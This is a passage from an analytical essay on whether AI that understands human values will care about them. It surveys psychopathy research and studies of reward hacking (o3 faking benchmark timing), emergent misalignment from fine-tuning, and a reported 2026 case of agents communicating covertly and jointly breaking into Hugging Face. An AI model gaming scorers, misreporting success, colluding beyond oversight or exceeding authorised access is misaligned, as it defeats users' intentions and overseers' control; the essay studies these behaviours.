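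The paper's title claims more than its data support. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and in four of the 11 dilemmas about causing direct harm for other people's benefit, the psychopaths said yes noticeably more often. The question "Would you do it?" also concerns conduct rather than right and wrong, but the groups also scored about the same on a second questionnaire, about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. Cima and colleagues inferred from the men's diagnosis and crimes how much they cared, rather than measuring it.

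Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), tested whether 109 prisoners could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse at sorting the acts. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that the hint made the task easier, that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and that prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. On this view, a clever prisoner can sort the acts correctly by picking up patterns in how other people talk. This criticism of the study has some force, but it rather helps Byrnes, because he has in mind someone who works out the norms by intelligence without feeling moved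 to follow them.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that people with more psychopathic traits differed only slightly in their moral judgments, too little to support the old view that psychopaths lack moral understanding. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) similarly reports that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

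Some results fit less well. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study that asked some Americans what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. It suggests that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) found that psychopathy affects some judgments about causing distress, and suggests that standard dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles. So feeling probably helps people learn some moral facts, which modestly supports Mitchell's argument.

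It seems that people can know most of their society's norms and care very little about them. Psychopaths also grow up in human society, so the upbringing that Mitchell expects to shape a machine's goals doesn't reliably produce concern for others even in humans. She could reply that psychopaths still want many things other humans want, such as money and status, and that general intelligence needs some human emotions but not all of them. This would save the integration claim, but it would also mean that a machine could be generally intelligent without the emotions that would keep it from harming people.

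The studies provide little evidence about very high intelligence. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only seven of their psychopaths, and the average was 82. The studies also can't show how common uncaring machines would be. Psychopaths are a small minority of people, but a machine would not inherit whatever makes most people care.

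## What language models show about knowing and caring

Language models allow a more direct test than prisoners do. Researchers can ask a model what its users want, watch what it does, then change its training and watch again. Few results from such experiments existed at the time of the Munk Debate, and most of the useful ones date from 2025 and 2026.

### What models now understand

In her December 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell wrote that none of the current alignment projects had done much to help machines reason about real situations. She also doubted that systems that learn passively from text could acquire common sense.

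These doubts are much harder to defend now. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that modern models understand their designers' intentions fairly well and can explain which behaviour would be undesirable. Even *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the inflated claims once made about talking apes, accepts that an AI system has mastered natural language.

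This is good evidence for the knowledge claim. If systems well short of superintelligence usually understand what a request means, a superintelligence almost certainly would. But current models still make mistakes. METR found that on some tasks o3, an OpenAI model, cheated and then reliably said that its actions fitted the user's intentions.

Mitchell's forecast that general intelligence was decades or centuries away also looks worse. At the debate she saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough for people to hand their decisions to it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They ran joint research projects for several days, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging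 Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents are not superintelligent, so "decades" may still prove right, but "centuries" now seems very unlikely. Mitchell could fairly reply that models no longer learn only passively, because companies also train them by trial and error on practical tasks. That would support her account of where common sense comes from, but not her forecast.

Some of her opponents were surprised as well. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Machines learned to understand English sentences long before they could do anything like control Earth's destiny, and the two sides disagree about how reassuring this is.

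### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, thought language models showed a fair amount about knowing and caring. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He argued that they had described two hard problems and that GPT-4 had made one of them look easier. He did not accuse them of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

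Getting a machine to care about human values is a separate problem from writing those values down in a form a machine could use, as a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. A machine that understood human values would not be enough to solve the second problem, because it might lie about them or stay silent. In the carbon dioxide example, the designers needed a source for p, the chance that a plan is what people meant. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he gave the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because its objective leaves out most of what Mickey Mouse cares about.

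Barnett observed that anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. GPT-4 also tended to do what he intended rather than what he literally said. He expected its successors to judge outcomes about as well as an average person, the standard he thought Yudkowsky's essay on wishes had set. He argued that the MIRI researchers should now expect alignment to be somewhat easier, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

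Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because designers have to get all of it into the machine's preferences. In his view, getting it into the machine's predictions helps only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Soares had similarly said that the hard part is making the machine care. Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language understanding would help. One commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that such ideas were worth pursuing but did not think they solved a major part of the problem.

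Barnett's argument should probably lower the estimate a little. Designers now have a usable source for p, which they lacked in 2016. But a powerful planner might pick a plan that deceives the rater, as plan D did in the earlier example, and a rater with an average person's judgement would be vulnerable to that.

In another exchange under the post, a commenter responded to Bensinger's point that the world corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its bad aims. The commenter said that trainers can penalize bad conduct just as they penalize false answers. Bensinger replied by describing an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi but makes diamonds, as its trainers intend, because it believes this will serve its own goal. Like Bostrom's pretending AI, it does nothing that training would correct. The example does not show which aims training usually produces.

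One reader asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not have them. Another thought that language models already care about people's preferences, and that the real difficulty is making powerful systems care robustly, so that they keep caring in unfamiliar situations and when they would gain more by doing something else. This framing is useful because researchers can test it.

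### Whether early concepts become motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. The essay reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would have strange, inhuman drives and would kill everyone.

Carlsmith accepts that a machine can know what "honesty" means without being honest. But language models learn such concepts very early, from an enormous amount of human writing, and he thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models want. By contrast, evolution could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently no human had the concept of a gene.

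A commenter under Barnett's post had already objected that a better world model makes every goal easier to point to, including the bad ones. The intended goal has to become easier to reach than its rivals, and early knowledge of human concepts doesn't guarantee that. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't refute Carlsmith's point. A concept that the machine has from the start is at least a candidate for its goal, and "be helpful" is a simpler description of good conduct than many of the alternatives.

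He also complains that people worried about AI count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Fairly basic training has produced models that mostly behave well, including in situations somewhat different from those in training.

The book's website gives the opposing view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* It argues that acting nicely 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent nice, because the AI could have many different reasons for acting that way, and most of them would not lead to a good future once it had the power to reshape the world. Even nearly complete human values might not be enough. As an illustration, not a forecast, the site suggests that a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

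This is a good reply to anyone who wants to let a machine run the world according to its own values, but Carlsmith wants machines that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He thinks this leaves more room for error. In his view, a machine with odd motives might still follow instructions reliably enough, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it processes pictures in an odd way. The website agrees, in a footnote, that a willingness to accept human correction matters more than a perfect list of values. But it questions whether that willingness would survive as the machine became more capable. Carlsmith himself calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, so the two sides are closer on this than the book's title suggests.

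### Models that know they are cheating

METR's 2025 study is about reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

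METR also took a task on which o3 often cheated, added various instructions, and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

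With so few runs, the differences between the rows could be due to chance. But misunderstanding can't explain much of the cheating, since o3 usually cheated even when it was told not to.

METR considers it possible that o3 treated the tests as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge, and suspects that o3 could tell the Alzheimer's story was contrived. But human testers took the same tasks with money at stake, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. Rogero also cites a 2026 study by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that models often overstated their success to users in real coding sessions rather than tests.

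Across METR's larger set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs, but on one research task it eventually cheated in every run. On the research tasks it could see the scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit. These results suggest that o3 gives some weight to what people meant, but too little. Rogero describes a more direct test from July 2026, in which researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, trained o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program prefer. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on.

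Other results are more encouraging. Rogero reports that Anthropic's researchers noticed that models which learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, and that they found a partial remedy. Ordinary training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from harder tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the scorer was allowed worked better. The model might still exploit the scorer, but it was now following instructions, so it did not learn to defy them. Here a model's understanding of what people want seems to affect what it learns to care about, which is closer to Mitchell's picture than to a planner with a fixed score.

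More capable models do not always cheat more. In one comparison that Rogero cites, they cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. In another, the more capable models cheated less overall. Developers' choices seem to affect how much a model cheats a good deal.

### A change of character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of further training, or fine-tuning, can change a model's apparent aims. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

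*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, including the recent Qwen3.5.

In the original work, the model showed no broad misalignment in tests when the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So writing bad code was not enough to make the model go wrong. It seems to have responded to what the bad code implied about the assistant's attitude to the user, which requires a good grasp of human intentions.

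Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after similar training. They found several patterns that correspond to badly behaved characters. Strengthening the most important one, the "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Some reasoning models wrote in their notes that they were taking on a "bad boy persona".

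These models understood their users. It seems wrong to say they had a settled dislike of people, because they appear to have had no very stable aim, only a character that a little training could change. Wang and colleagues also reversed the change, removing the misalignment with just 200 examples of good behaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can be less complete than they look. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code in its training, the rate rose to 25%. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the effect in models trained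 on insecure code.

In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness that didn't mention the sea. The model seems to have kept its general knowledge while its behavior changed with the topic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding keeps a model's aims good.

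Still, the spread from writing bad code to praising Nazis shows that a model's values are connected to some extent. This gives the integration claim some support, but the bad values are as closely connected as the good ones.

The characters probably come in part from the human writing that models are first trained on, which includes villains as well as helpful assistants. Wang and colleagues caused broad misalignment using only a reward for wrong answers. A reward carries very little information, so they suspect that the training drew on something already in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. Neither study varied the original training text, so they can't show how much different text would have improved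 the models' motives. Their results fit Carlsmith's suggestion that human concepts learned early supply the material for later motives.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The 2026 break-in is a better test than most laboratory experiments because nobody designed it to produce misconduct. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit flaws in particular pieces of test software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them did most of the early searching for ways to cheat.

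METR's investigators used AI agents to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. The classifiers labeled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score them, or access to it. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 seemed mainly to want to find solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

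The agents usually knew that nobody had asked for the attack. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. METR checked a smaller sample for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of their task, and found none. So this was not Bengio's case of a machine that does harm without realising it.

The agents also showed concern for some norms. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

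A desire for high scores doesn't explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others, and 21 of the 100 gave helping their peers or strengthening the group as a reason for joining. Their motives seem to have included some concern for rules and a good deal of concern for other agents, but too little for what the people in charge wanted. These motives are recognisably human, which fits Carlsmith's observation that misbehaving models have so far mostly pursued goals people can understand.

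### Mitchell's explanation

Mitchell does not think such behaviour shows that a machine has intentions of its own. She attributes the lies and apparent schemes of language models to role-play and to the way companies train them. In 2025 she said of such a model, "I don't think it has a self, but it can act like it does." In Scientific American, she said of the 2026 incidents, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. In her view, the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

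Work on emergent misalignment supports her explanation quite well. She is also right that people made the break-in possible, by giving agents impossible hacking tasks and a shared system for communicating. But OpenAI had asked the agents to hack one set of targets, and they attacked another they knew was off limits. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, stressed this in the same article. He added that similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, all of which have enormous financial reasons to get rid of it.

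Role-play and training explain why a language model has a motive, or appears to have one. They don't show that a machine which understands people will act on their behalf, which is the premise missing from Mitchell's argument at the debate. If language models want nothing, as she said in 2023, then they don't want to help people either, and their good behaviour depends on which character their training and circumstances bring out.
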